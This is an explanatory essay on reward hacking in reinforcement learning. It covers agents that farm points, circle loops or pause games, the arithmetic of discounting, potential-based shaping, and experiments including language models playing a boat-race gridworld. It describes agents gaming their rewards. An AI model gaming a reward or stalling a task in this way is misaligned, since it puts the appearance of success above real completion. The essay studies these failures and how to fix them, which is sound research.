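The researchers also tried penalizing the agent instead of blocking it. Each death on Level 1 brought a penalty larger than the reward the agent could earn in an entire episode, so no optimal policy would include dying on purpose. Deaths became much less frequent, but the rate didn't appear to be approaching zero. In a parallel experiment with the game Pong, the researchers traced the remaining mistakes to forgetting. Once an agent stops making a mistake, it no longer receives the penalty, and further training can erase what it learned. When they switched off learning in an agent that had mastered Pong, it attempted far fewer of these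 mistakes. They didn't run this test on Road Runner, so forgetting is only a possible explanation there.

### Who camped in NetHack?

The NetHack story is different because it isn't clear that the agents learned the behaviour. Dharna and colleagues write that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition "learned to 'camp'" in the early levels of the dungeon and repeatedly kill monsters, when they were supposed to be working towards the amulet. But *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), the competition report they cite, attributes much of this to the people who entered.

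The organizers ranked entries by the number of games won, then by median score, then by mean score. Nobody came close to winning a game, so the median decided the order. The organizers knew that score was an imperfect measure. People who win NetHack score nearly 7 million on average, but a player can win with as little as 12,200, and some experts try to score low as a challenge.

The median also meant that the way to move up was to do better with weak characters. Each game began with a different kind of character, from sturdy Valkyries and Samurai to feeble Tourists and Healers, and a spectacular game does no more for a median than a fairly good one. One in 20 of the winning agent's Valkyries scored over 30,000, but the agent's median score was just 5,300.

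Hambro and colleagues observed that entries adapted through "intentional restriction of the agent" to the top levels, which keeps weak characters away from dangerous monsters. This restriction probably also explains why so many characters fainted from hunger, because food runs out if a character doesn't explore. Some agents ended a game early once they reached a certain score, to avoid using up the time allowed for thousands of test games. In their conclusion, Hambro and colleagues write that "many teams indulged in strategies" that raised the score at the expense of progress through the dungeon.

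The top three entries overall were hand-coded and involved no learning, so they didn't learn their behavior from the score. Two entries showed signs of being kept to the first level, both in the category for agents that used neural networks. One was the winner of that category, from a team called RAPH. Hand-written rules decided which skill its agent used, and hand-written code explored the dungeon. The neural network controlled only the fighting, when a monster was near. Since the part that learned didn't decide where to go, the agent could hardly have learned to stay on the first level, and somebody almost certainly programmed it to do so.

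The other entry placed third in the category, and Hambro and colleagues don't explain why it stayed on the first level. It might have learned to do this from training on the score, or its makers might have imposed it. So the report supports the claim that entries gave up progress for score, but not that many agents *learned* to. The teams could win a share of $20,000 in prizes by maximizing a proxy, and at least some of them deliberately gave up progress for score, as the boat had learned to do in training.

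### Replacing the score

Hambro and colleagues recommended that future competitions find a better measure. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) proposed one in *BALROG*, a set of games for testing language models. They dropped NetHack's score because winning games can end with anything from a few hundred thousand points to several million, so the score is a poor guide to how close a player is to winning.

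Their measure comes from a large collection of games played by people. For each dungeon level and each experience level, which a character gains mainly by killing monsters, they calculated how often players who got that far went on to win. An agent's progress is the higher of the two probabilities for the levels it reaches, with 0 percent for the start and 100 percent for a win. The best model they tested in 2024 averaged about 1.6 percent.

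This measure is harder to inflate than the score, but it is still a proxy. The probabilities are based on human players, who mostly reach deep levels because they play well. An agent that ran down every staircase it found and died on arrival would get credit for reaching a depth where human players have much better prospects. Because the measure takes the higher of the two numbers, an agent can also make some progress by fighting, without going down at all.

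Results from 2026 suggest that this happens. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, compared language models that played NetHack one basic command at a time with models that could call ready-made routines, such as one for exploring a level. They also reported progress and the depth reached, because the score isn't always aligned with winning. But they still used the change in score as the reward when they trained two of the models further.

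With basic commands, training raised the average score of both models about ninefold, from 22 to 203 and from 36 to 335. The average deepest level they reached rose only from 1.1 to 1.5 and from 1.2 to 1.5, so they often never left the first level. For Qwen-3.5-4B, the higher-scoring of the two, progress on the BALROG measure rose from 0.3 to 1.9 percent. The same model without this training, but with the ready-made routines, got only 1.5 percent even though it went deeper, to level 2.5 on average. The trained model probably scored higher because it had gained experience by killing monsters near the surface.

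This looks a lot like camping, but models that had the routines reached level 5 on average, or close to it, after training with the same reward. NetHack awards points for going deeper as well as for killing monsters, and these models could explore well enough to earn the points for depth. The models with basic commands may have stayed on the first level mostly because they were bad at finding the stairs. As with Road Runner, an apparent fault in the reward can be partly a lack of skill. None of the agents that Cupiał and colleagues tested came close to winning the game.

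### What a collection can show

Dharna and colleagues conclude from their anecdotes that unexpected behaviour is common in modern AI. They looked for surprises that arose while researchers were working on something else, and mostly left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. This is a sensible rule, because it means that nobody was trying to make the boat or the Pokémon agent misbehave. But the collection isn't independent of earlier ones. Victoria Krakovna co-wrote both this collection and DeepMind's 2020 article, and the boat appears in both.

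Separate groups have run into the same strategies, which is the best evidence that they recur. Two groups saw StarCraft agents farm shields, and Saunders and colleagues saw an exploit in Road Runner that others had already reported. Reinforcement learning and evolution strategies have both produced loops, and as early as 1998 a simulated bicycle rode in circles to collect shaping rewards. It would be hard to blame all of these cases on one careless laboratory or one faulty algorithm.

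These reports don't show how often agents behave this way, because the collections leave out the agents that didn't. Chrabaszcz and colleagues come closest to providing a rate. They trained agents on eight Atari games, running each method three times on each game, and published all the scores. They describe agents farming points in two of the games, Q*bert and Alien. But they chose the games to cover different levels of difficulty and described the behaviour they found interesting, so two in eight isn't an estimate of how often agents farm points.

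## When circling or stalling is the best strategy

It is unknown whether circling was the optimal policy for OpenAI's boat, but a few lines of arithmetic can answer the question for an example with invented numbers. The answer depends partly on things a designer might hardly think about, such as the discount factor.

### A finish line ten steps away

Suppose a boat is 10 steps from a finish line. Crossing the line earns 100 points and ends the episode. The boat can also circle a three-step loop any number of times, returning to where it began and earning 3 points at the end of each lap. Nothing else changes the score.

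Going straight to the finish returns 100γ¹⁰. Circling for ever returns

3γ³ + 3γ⁶ + 3γ⁹ + … = 3γ³ / (1 − γ³)

With the course and points unchanged, raising the discount factor γ from 0.98 to 0.99 changes the optimal policy from finishing to circling forever. At 0.98, finishing is worth about 82 and circling about 48. At 0.99, finishing is worth about 90 and circling about 98. The optimal policy changes at about γ = 0.989.

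Kevin Murphy interprets the discount factor γ as a chance of 1 − γ that everything stops at each step, which helps explain this. With γ = 0.99, the boat has about 100 steps on average, and the loop gives one point per step, so circling should bring in roughly as much as the prize for finishing. With γ = 0.98, the boat has only about 50 steps, so circling should bring in about half as much.

Circling for a while and then finishing never beats both circling forever and heading straight for the finish, because the boat faces the same choice after every lap. A lap earns 3 points three steps from now and delays the finish by three steps. At γ = 0.99, those points are worth 2.9 now and the delay lowers the value of finishing by 2.7, so the boat should do the lap and every lap after it. At γ = 0.98, the points are worth 2.8 and the delay lowers the value of finishing by 4.8, so the boat shouldn't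 do even one lap.

| γ | Finishing | Circling for ever | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.83 | circle |
| 0.9 | 34.9 | 8.1 | finish |
| 0.98 | 81.7 | 48.0 | finish |
| 0.99 | 90.4 | 98.0 | circle |
| 0.999 | 99.0 | 998 | circle |

As γ approaches 1, the value of finishing can't exceed 100, but the value of circling grows without limit. With no discounting and no time limit, any loop with a positive reward is worth more than any finite prize. Raising the prize therefore helps only up to a point. A prize of 109 would make the boat finish at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 0.999 the prize would have to be more than 1,000.

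Circling is also the better strategy at the other end of the table, where the discount factor γ is below about 0.63, because the finish is discounted so heavily that a few nearby points are worth more. So a designer can't simply lower γ until the circling stops. If the finish were 100 steps away instead of 10, no discount factor would make finishing the better choice.

### The bicycle and the ball

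The best-known early case of circling comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Randløv and Alstrøm tried to teach an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

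Riding in a circle with a radius of 20 metres brings the bicycle up to 40 metres closer to a distant goal, then takes it 40 metres away again. If each metre of approach earned a point and moving away lost none, every lap would earn about 40 points and leave the bicycle no closer to the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm recognized that their reward function rewarded this behaviour. This explains what the agent gained from circling, but it doesn't prove that circling earned more than reaching the goal would have.

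The original problem was a reward for progress that ignored backward steps, but later accounts change the story slightly. In course slides, Brown University (2024) describes a bicycle that gets extra reward for staying balanced. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the agent may do best to circle and keep collecting that reward. This example is reasonable, but it is partly stalling, because the agent avoids a risk as well as collecting points.

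The same slides describe a robot soccer player that is supposed to score goals and gets an extra reward for getting the ball. The rewards for touching the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring. Play continues after a goal, so the best strategy is the one that earns reward fastest. If a robot can touch the ball once a second but score only once every five minutes, a goal has to be worth about 300 touches, minus the touches it makes on the way to scoring. A designer might make a goal worth 10 or 50 touches because goals matter more, and still get a robot that stands tapping the ball.

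### Extra rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of shaping to extra rewards that lack a particular form, and proved that rewards with that form are safe. The designer first gives every state, meaning every situation the agent can be in, a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. One natural choice is minus the distance to the goal, so that the potential rises as the agent approaches. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

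F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Apart from the γ, this is the change in potential. The agent gains reward when the potential goes up and loses reward when it goes down.

Klassen illustrates the difference with a bicycle on a row of four positions, with the goal beyond the last one. Each move between positions loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. To encourage the bicycle to move right, a designer might add 3 points for every move in that direction. A move right then earns 2 points and a move left loses 1, so the bicycle can go back and forth forever, gaining a point every two moves. If the four positions instead have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move right still earns 2 points, but a move left loses 4. Going back and forth now loses 2 points per round trip, as it did before the designer added anything.

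To see why this works in general, suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. With discounting, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. After n steps, the total is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

In an endless episode with γ below 1, the first term shrinks towards zero if the potentials are bounded. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it depends only on where the agent starts. The extra rewards therefore change every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best, and a policy that was close to optimal remains exactly as close.

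If the episode can end, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) might make ending in one place more rewarding than ending in another. The simplest solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. Klassen's bicycle has a potential of 9 at the goal, but this does no harm. There is only one goal and no discounting, so every route to it gains the same 9 points.

Klassen's slides give a different proof of the theorem, using the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that can follow. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for the original task turns it into the equation for the task with the extra rewards. The value of every action available in state s therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change.

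Ng and colleagues also showed that this form is necessary, but only in a limited sense. Any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, could make a worse policy optimal, and a designer needs to know more about the task to rule this out. Some of these changes are harmless in a particular task. The rewards in the boat example's three-step loop don't come from a potential, but at γ = 0.98 the boat's best policy is still to finish. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. The 1999 result is most useful to designers who don't know the task well enough to make that kind of calculation, which is probably most designers.

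### A theorem about loops

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved a related result in *ViStep-RL* while developing a method for training agents on long visual tasks. In one such task, the agent reads text in a series of images and later has to say which image contained a certain word. The method splits each task into subgoals, checks which ones the agent has achieved with proper evidence, and scores the agent's progress from 0 to 1.

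Chen and colleagues call a reward *loop-neutral* if the agent earns nothing in total whenever its progress changes and then returns to its starting value. They proved that a reward based on progress before and after each step is loop-neutral only if it is a difference, h(new progress) − h(old progress), for some function h. Conversely, any such difference is loop-neutral.

The proof needs only three loops. Let F(φ, ψ) be the reward for going from progress φ to progress ψ, and let h(x) be the reward for going from 0 to x. Staying at 0 is a loop, so F(0, 0) = 0. Going from 0 to x and back again is also a loop, so the way back must pay −h(x). The last loop goes from 0 to φ, then to ψ, and back to 0, which gives

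h(φ) + F(φ, ψ) − h(ψ) = 0

and therefore F(φ, ψ) = h(ψ) − h(φ). The bicycle's reward fails this test because the way back paid 0.

This theorem leaves out discounting. In the discounted form used by Ng and colleagues, a single lap can leave a small net reward. Suppose the potential is minus the number of steps to the finish, and the boat starts at −10. At γ = 0.99, each three-step lap then yields an extra reward worth about 0.3. This adds no incentive to circle, because the discounted extra rewards total 10 whether the boat finishes or circles for ever.

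Chen and colleagues also show what can go wrong when an agent is rewarded at every step for its total progress so far. Suppose a task has ten equal subgoals, the last of which is to give the answer, and the agent has 32 steps. An agent that achieves the first nine subgoals immediately and never answers gets 0.9 at every step, or 28.8 in total. An agent that progresses steadily and answers correctly on the last step gets only 16.5 in total. If the reward at each step is instead the change in progress, the agent that finishes gets a total of 1 and the other gets 0.9.

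The comparison is a little unfair because it is between a fast agent that doesn't finish and a slow one that does. An equally fast agent that answered on the last step would get 28.9, so never answering isn't the optimal policy here. But the example proves that this reward can rank a failure far above a success.

Rewarding the change in progress doesn't prevent every kind of stalling either. Chen and colleagues' full reward deducts the average value of one subgoal for each error, including a wrong answer. With ten equal subgoals, a right answer gains 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.1. An agent that has done everything else, but is less than 50 percent likely to be right, scores higher on average by not answering. A designer may want an unsure agent not to answer, but the task would still be unfinished.

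### When the points are the game

Potential-based shaping, sometimes suggested as the answer to cases like the boat in CoastRunners, would not have helped there if circling was already optimal under the game's score. The theorem guarantees that the extra rewards don't change the optimal policy, even when nobody wants that policy.

In the boat example with γ = 0.99, circling is worth about 98 and finishing about 90. If the designer adds a potential equal to minus the number of steps to the finish, both values rise by 10, to about 108 and 100. Every step towards the finish now brings an immediate reward, but circling forever is still the best strategy. To make finishing the better choice, the designer has to change the original points or the course.

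Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives another way to understand this limit. Many learning methods keep an estimate of the return from each action, called a Q-value, and improve it with experience. Wiewiora proved that a learner whose first estimates come from the potential makes the same updates as one that starts without them but receives the extra rewards. So this kind of shaping works like a good first guess. It can help an agent find the finish line sooner, but if circling yields a higher return, the agent will correct the guess with enough experience.

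The speed-up may also be small. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal gains in learning speed compared with ordinary shaping. The main advantage was that the results depended much less on the size of the extra rewards.

A designer may have good reason to reward something an agent can repeat. In Tetris, the player scores by filling a row, which disappears, and then filling another. A program that clears millions of lines is repeating a loop and collecting a point each time, and everybody considers it a very good player. In terms of rewards and states, this loop is the same as the one in the lagoon, except that the designer wanted the program to clear lines.

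### Playing well, then pausing

As an example of stalling, suppose that losing a game of Tetris subtracts 10 points, each cleared line adds 1, pausing adds nothing, and, for now, future points are not discounted. Near the end of a game, a player might expect to clear half a line before losing. Playing on then has an expected score of 0.5 − 10 = −9.5, while pausing forever scores 0.

The agent shouldn't pause at the start of the game, because each line is worth a point and it can still pause later. The optimal policy is to play as well as possible and pause only when the risk of losing outweighs the lines it could still clear. Suppose that losing subtracts 10 points, and that the next piece has a 30 percent chance of completing a line and a 2 percent chance of ending the game. Playing it is worth 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 points, plus whatever the agent can earn afterwards, so it should play. If the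 chance of losing is 5 percent, playing the piece is worth 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 points, and the agent should pause unless it can expect to earn enough afterwards to make up for this.

So even with this reward, an optimal agent would play quite differently from Murphy's program, which had another objective and stacked its pieces badly before pausing. An agent that plays badly and then pauses avoids the 10-point loss but gives up all the lines it could have cleared earlier.

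A designer who adds a penalty to discourage losing also gives the agent a reason to pause. According to *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning*, most researchers' versions simply award one point per line. Without a penalty, playing on in the example is worth 0.5 and pausing is still worth 0, so the agent should play until it loses.

### Why Tetris has to end

If players couldn't pause, the 10-point penalty would not change the optimal policy, at least without discounting, because every player would eventually lose and incur it. Burgiel (1997) proved in *How to Lose at Tetris* that every player eventually loses when pieces are picked at random, using a sequence of pieces that no player can survive.

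The sequence alternates between the two zigzag pieces, S and Z. *Cheating at Tetris*, an article in Chalkdust magazine, explains how they cause trouble. A careful player can stack S pieces in some columns and Z pieces in others, each column two squares wide. But the board is ten squares wide and fits only five such columns, so one of the shapes gets only two. Those two columns grow faster than the rest. When they reach the top, the player has to put a piece in a column of the other shape, which leaves a hole. The player can fill such holes only a limited number of times without making new ones elsewhere, so the holes accumulate until the game is over.

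According to the Hard Drop Tetris Wiki, the alternating sequence always ends a game on a standard board before 70,000 pieces have fallen. If all seven shapes are equally likely, the chance that the next 70,000 pieces will follow this pattern is about 1 in 10 to the power of 59,157. Real players lose through their own mistakes long before such a sequence would appear. Some versions of the game deal the seven shapes in shuffled batches, so the sequence can't occur, and in some of these a player can play forever without losing.

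Burgiel's result applies to players who keep placing pieces. Bertsekas and Ioffe (1996) used it in *Temporal Differences-Based Policy Iteration and Applications in Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, where they trained a program to play Tetris. The program could choose only where to put each piece and how to turn it, so every policy eventually ended the game. A pause button would have allowed a policy that never ended it.

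### Policies that may never finish

Mathematicians studied this situation long before a program paused Tetris. In a *stochastic shortest path problem*, a traveller moves between places, each move has a cost, and chance may affect where a move leads. The aim is to reach a destination at the lowest expected cost. Costs can be negative, which makes them rewards.

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, call a policy *proper* if it is certain to reach the destination eventually from every starting point, and *improper* otherwise. A policy that circles or pauses forever is improper.

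Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis then give two conditions under which an improper policy can't be the best choice. At least one proper policy must exist, and every improper policy must have an infinite cost from at least one starting point. When chance plays no part, the second condition means that every loop away from the destination has a positive total cost. They prove that some proper policy is optimal under these conditions and a technical requirement that always holds when the traveller has a finite number of choices.

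A designer can therefore check whether an agent can go round any loop without a net loss of reward. If it can, finishing is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. It might still be, as the boat example shows for some discount factors, but the designer has to work it out.

Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, give an example that is almost as small as possible. There is one place besides the destination. The traveller can stay there, at a cost of a per step, or go to the destination, at a cost of b. With no discounting, there are three cases that matter here:

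- If a is negative, staying earns something at every step, so the traveller should stay for ever. This is point farming.
- If a is zero and b is positive, staying is free and finishing costs something, so the traveller should again stay for ever. This is the paused game.
- If a is positive, staying for ever has an infinite cost, so the traveller should finish, however large b is.

The example also shows that an optimal stall may be hard to find, even by calculation. Value iteration, a standard method, starts with a guess at the lowest possible cost and repeatedly corrects it. In the paused game, the lowest cost is 0, but each correction only lowers guesses above b to b and leaves others unchanged. The method therefore gives the right answer only if the first guess is 0. Policy iteration, another standard method, can start with the policy of finishing and stop there, because staying for one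 step and then finishing costs the same. So even with a flawed reward, an agent might keep finishing its games because its training method failed to find the stall.

### What repairs can break

The most direct way to stop point farming is to award the loop's points only once. In the boat example with γ = 0.99, the boat would do one lap and then go to the finish, because the first 3 points are still worth the delay.

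For this to work, the agent's input has to include what it has already collected. Otherwise, a detour from the same position is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not, but the input is identical in both cases. In one experiment in the 1999 paper, an agent had to pick up numbered flags in order, and its input included the flags it had already picked up. A single number is enough to record this when the order is fixed. If the agent can collect targets in any order, each extra target doubles the number of possible combinations, so 20 targets give over a million combinations for every position on the course.

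An agent rewarded only once for something can still undo it without losing the reward. If a soccer robot gets a reward only for its first touch, it has no reason to keep tapping the ball, but it loses nothing by then giving the ball away. Basing the reward on differences in potential avoids this, because the robot would lose the reward when it gave the ball away. One-time rewards also don't prevent pausing, because pausing never earned a reward.

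A small cost for every step works against both circling and pausing. With no discounting, any positive cost makes an endless pause infinitely expensive, which is what Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's condition requires. Discounting weakens this. At γ = 0.99, a cost of 0.1 for every paused step adds up to

0.1 + 0.099 + 0.098 + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

and losing the game now also costs 10. So 0.1 per step makes an endless pause exactly as bad as losing at once, and the designer needs slightly more to make pausing worse. In general, the cost per step has to be more than 1 − γ times the cost of losing. At γ = 0.9, it would have to be more than 1 point.

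The same penalty of 0.1 per step is just enough to make the boat finish when γ = 0.99, since finishing is then worth 89.5 and circling 88.1. At γ = 0.999, the penalty would have to be about 0.91 per step, nearly all the reward the loop earns per step.

Step penalties make any ending attractive, including a bad one. Suppose a maze has an exit 50 steps away with a reward of 20, and a pit two steps away with a penalty of 10. If each step carries a penalty of 1 and there is no discounting, walking to the exit returns 20 − 50 = −30. Jumping into the pit returns −10 − 2 = −12, so the optimal policy is to jump. The step penalty stops the agent wasting time, as the designer intended, but the agent never reaches the exit.

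Tetris has the same problem. Each piece has four squares and a row has ten, so even a perfect player clears only 0.4 lines per piece in the long run. If each piece carried a penalty of 0.5, a player who survived forever would net −0.1 per piece, which at γ = 0.99 adds up to about −10, the same as losing at once. With any higher penalty, the best strategy from an empty board would be to lose as quickly as possible. Bertsekas and Ioffe had a similar problem when they tried replacing the score with a penalty for every increase in the height of the wall of bricks. They had to count the increases over a fixed number of pieces, because a good player lasts longer and would accumulate more of them than a bad one.

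A time limit guarantees that the episode ends, but the agent may still complete the task only at the last moment, or not at all. If the boat has 100 steps and there is no discounting, its best plan is to do 30 laps and then go to the finish, arriving on the last step with 190 points. Going straight there would earn 100. The boat finishes the race but spends 90 percent of the time circling. If the prize for finishing were less than 9 points, it would do better to keep circling until time ran out. The agent also has to know how much time is left, because the best move from a given position depends on it.

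A time limit in Tetris doesn't remove the incentive to pause if running out of time carries no penalty, because pausing until the end is still worth 0 points and losing is still worth −10. The designer could treat running out of time as a loss. This works if there is no discounting, because the agent then loses 10 points whatever it does and may as well clear some lines. But at γ = 0.99, a 10-point penalty 1,000 steps away counts for only 0.0004 points now, so an agent about to lose would still do better to pause and delay the loss.

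Whether a limit prevents stalling also depends on what it counts. In their version that penalized height, Bertsekas and Ioffe ended each episode after 10 to 100 pieces and added a penalty of 5 to 20 for losing before then. Their program could not pause, but if it could have, the limit would not have stopped it from stalling, because no pieces fall while the game is paused.

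## Experiments that isolate the cause

Researchers have studied what agents learn in practice by building small tasks whose best strategies they already knew, or by changing one part of a task and retraining the agent.

### A tie on a small track

The best-known of these tasks is a simplified CoastRunners from DeepMind. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) puts a boat on a square track of eight cells around a central wall. Every second cell has an arrow pointing clockwise. The boat earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow cell in the arrow's direction, and every step costs 1 point. An episode lasts 100 steps. The researchers wanted the boat to do laps as fast as possible, so they kept a second score, hidden from the agent, that counts clockwise movement minus counter-clockwise movement.

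Each arrow earns 3 points and each step loses 1. A lap takes eight steps and passes four arrows, so it earns 12 − 8 = 4 points, or 0.5 per step. The boat can also average 0.5 per step by repeatedly stepping onto an arrow and back off it, since stepping on earns 3 − 1 = 2 points and stepping back loses 1. Over 100 steps, both strategies earn 50 points. If the hidden score adds 1 for each clockwise step and subtracts 1 for each counterclockwise step, lapping gets 100 and stepping back and forth gets 0.

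Lapping earns the same rewards in the same order as stepping back and forth: 2, −1, 2, −1 and so on. The two strategies therefore tie at every discount factor. Both are optimal, because the boat can't enter arrows on two steps in a row.

Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps with each of 20 random seeds. They discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was sometimes unstable. Both algorithms learned to earn a high reward by moving back and forth instead of going around the track.

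The tie explains why they could do this, but not why both did. One plausible reason is that the shorter loop is easier to learn, but this is a guess that needs a test.

The agent needs the right move in only two cells to go back and forth, but in all eight to complete a lap. One could test whether this explains the behavior by making laps slightly more rewarding and measuring how large the advantage must be before the agents start completing them.

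The tie also makes this boat different from OpenAI's, which earned more by circling than a boat could by racing normally. Leike and colleagues correctly remark that their reward isn't potential-based, but making it so wouldn't fix the problem. A reward from a potential based on the boat's position would cancel out over a lap too, because a lap also ends where it began. The boat would then lose 1 point per step whatever it did. A designer who wants laps has to reward the direction of travel, as the hidden score does.

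In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), ten agents trained on the hidden score behaved well, while training on the visible reward alone led to the back-and-forth exploit. This is good evidence that the visible reward caused the exploit, although the paper mentions the comparison only in passing.

### Language models on the same track

Language models have since played the boat race, and some of their failures look like exploits but earn little. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave several models the track as text and 50 steps to play, without explaining the goal or the reward. A boat can earn at most 25 visible points and 50 hidden points in that time. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did laps and averaged 24.1 visible points and 48.4 hidden points. GPT-5-mini looped between two cells and averaged 9.4 and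 12.7.

GPT-5-mini's loop was a poor way to earn reward as well as to race. Going back and forth across an arrow from the start would have earned the full 25 visible points, but in the run that Çağatan and Zhao illustrate, the model settled into the loop only after step 36.

Çağatan and Zhao also told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, that its goal was to complete laps. Its average hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, and its visible reward from −19.9 to 6.8. Because the model had been losing about 20 points of visible reward per episode, its earlier behaviour was not an exploit, although Çağatan and Zhao call it a clear one. The model was failing to identify the task, and the instruction helped.

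*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) reports a similar case in a shorter race. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did laps by default, earning 10 visible points and 20 hidden points. Gallego then had the model review its rewards after each batch of attempts and write itself new instructions. After three rounds, the median result over three seeds was −5 visible points and −10 hidden points. Gallego describes this as reward hacking, but the visible reward fell too. When the model also received a warning for each counter-clockwise step, it kept doing laps.

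### Too much praise

A programmer wrote the reward for the boat race, but people can also train an agent directly, by watching it and pressing one key to reward it and another to punish it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, an early study of this method by Knox and Stone, examined 46 people who had taught agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. It found that 45 of them gave more reward than punishment, and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines a game, and their trainers still mostly rewarded them.

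When most moves earn praise, some loop of moves is likely to earn more praise than punishment. Knox and Stone call this a *positive circuit*. Without discounting, repeating such a loop eventually earns more than any prize for finishing, as in the boat example.

To test this, they kept the rewards fixed and varied only the discount factor. In their driving task, a car has to go back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. For each of 19 trainers, they built a model that predicted how that person would reward each action, and trained new agents on its predictions. Each agent had 4,000 episodes of up to 400 steps.

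The agents got the worst possible result, running out of time without reaching the goal, under all 19 models with γ = 1 and under 18 with γ = 0.99. Knox and Stone watched agents from five of the models at γ = 1, and all five were going in circles. Under every model, the agent collected more predicted praise at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The agents at γ = 1 had performed well early in training before they stopped reaching the goal, much like the StarCraft agents that learned to win and then switched to farming shields.

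Knox and Stone point out a weakness in this experiment. The people had originally trained agents that considered only immediate reward, and might have given different feedback to agents that looked further ahead. In a second experiment, 42 people recruited online each taught an agent to cross a small maze. Each agent used one of five discount factors from the start, so trainers could adapt their feedback to its behavior, and some tried. One trainer whose agent used γ = 0.9 said that only the punishment key had any effect.

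Even so, agents reached the goal less often as the discount factor rose. Each group had only seven to ten people, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0006). At the end, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one positive circuit.

Knox and Stone set γ to 0, so that the agent considers only the reward for its next action. The agents stopped looping and reached their goals. This works because a trainer judges every move, including the early ones. It would have been a bad idea for the boat in the previous section, which had nothing to gain from racing until it crossed the line. The drawback of setting γ to 0 is that the agent learns which moves its trainer likes but not what they are for, so if someone blocked the usual route, it would have no goal to guide it to another.

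### Feedback that stops too soon

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei suggested human feedback and imitation as fixes for the circling boat. Later experiments showed that both can cause stalling if researchers set them up badly.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents without giving them the game's score. A person compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behavior and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the agent's reward. Normally the comparisons continued throughout training, so the network was also trained on behavior the agent had recently learned.

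In one variation, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. Some of the resulting Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. A program made the comparisons in this test, always preferring the clip with the higher score, so careless human judging did not cause the behavior.

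Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent's behaviour changed after the comparisons stopped, so the network had learned only part of the true reward. Early Pong agents often miss the ball, so the first clips presumably taught the network more about losing points than about winning them. Continuing the feedback throughout training fixed the problem, and agents did nearly as well as those trained on the score in the ordinary way. However, the researchers say only that the endless rallies happened "sometimes", and they ran each variation about three times.

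### Imitators that avoid the end

Imitation can fail because of how the training software treats the end of an episode. In one common method, a neural network called a *discriminator* learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for actions that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) points out that a popular version of this reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the expert took the action. The agent earns nothing more once the episode ends, so it gains by keeping the episode going even if the expert finished quickly.

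Their smallest example has a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal. The agent does the same, except that it first returns from the middle to the start once. By their calculation, the step from start to middle earns about 0.3, the step to the goal earns about 0.48, and the step back earns 0, because the expert never takes it. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route returns

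0.3 + 0.99 × 0.48 ≈ 0.77

and the route with the detour returns

0.3 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.3 + 0.97 × 0.48 ≈ 1.06

The agent therefore earns more by imitating the first step twice than by imitating the expert. With these rewards, the direct route is better only if γ is below about 0.73. In real training the discriminator keeps changing, so the example shows the agent's incentive at one moment, not its final behavior.

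Kostrikov and colleagues also tested the problem on a simulated robot arm that had to reach for a block or push it next to another. With the always-positive reward, the arm completely failed to learn from 600 human demonstrations. They then had the discriminator judge the end of the episode as a situation with its own reward. If the expert's episodes end at the goal, the arm now earns reward for ending there too. With this change, it quickly learned the tasks. The researchers measured success by whether the arm completed the tasks, so the change did more than stop the stalling.

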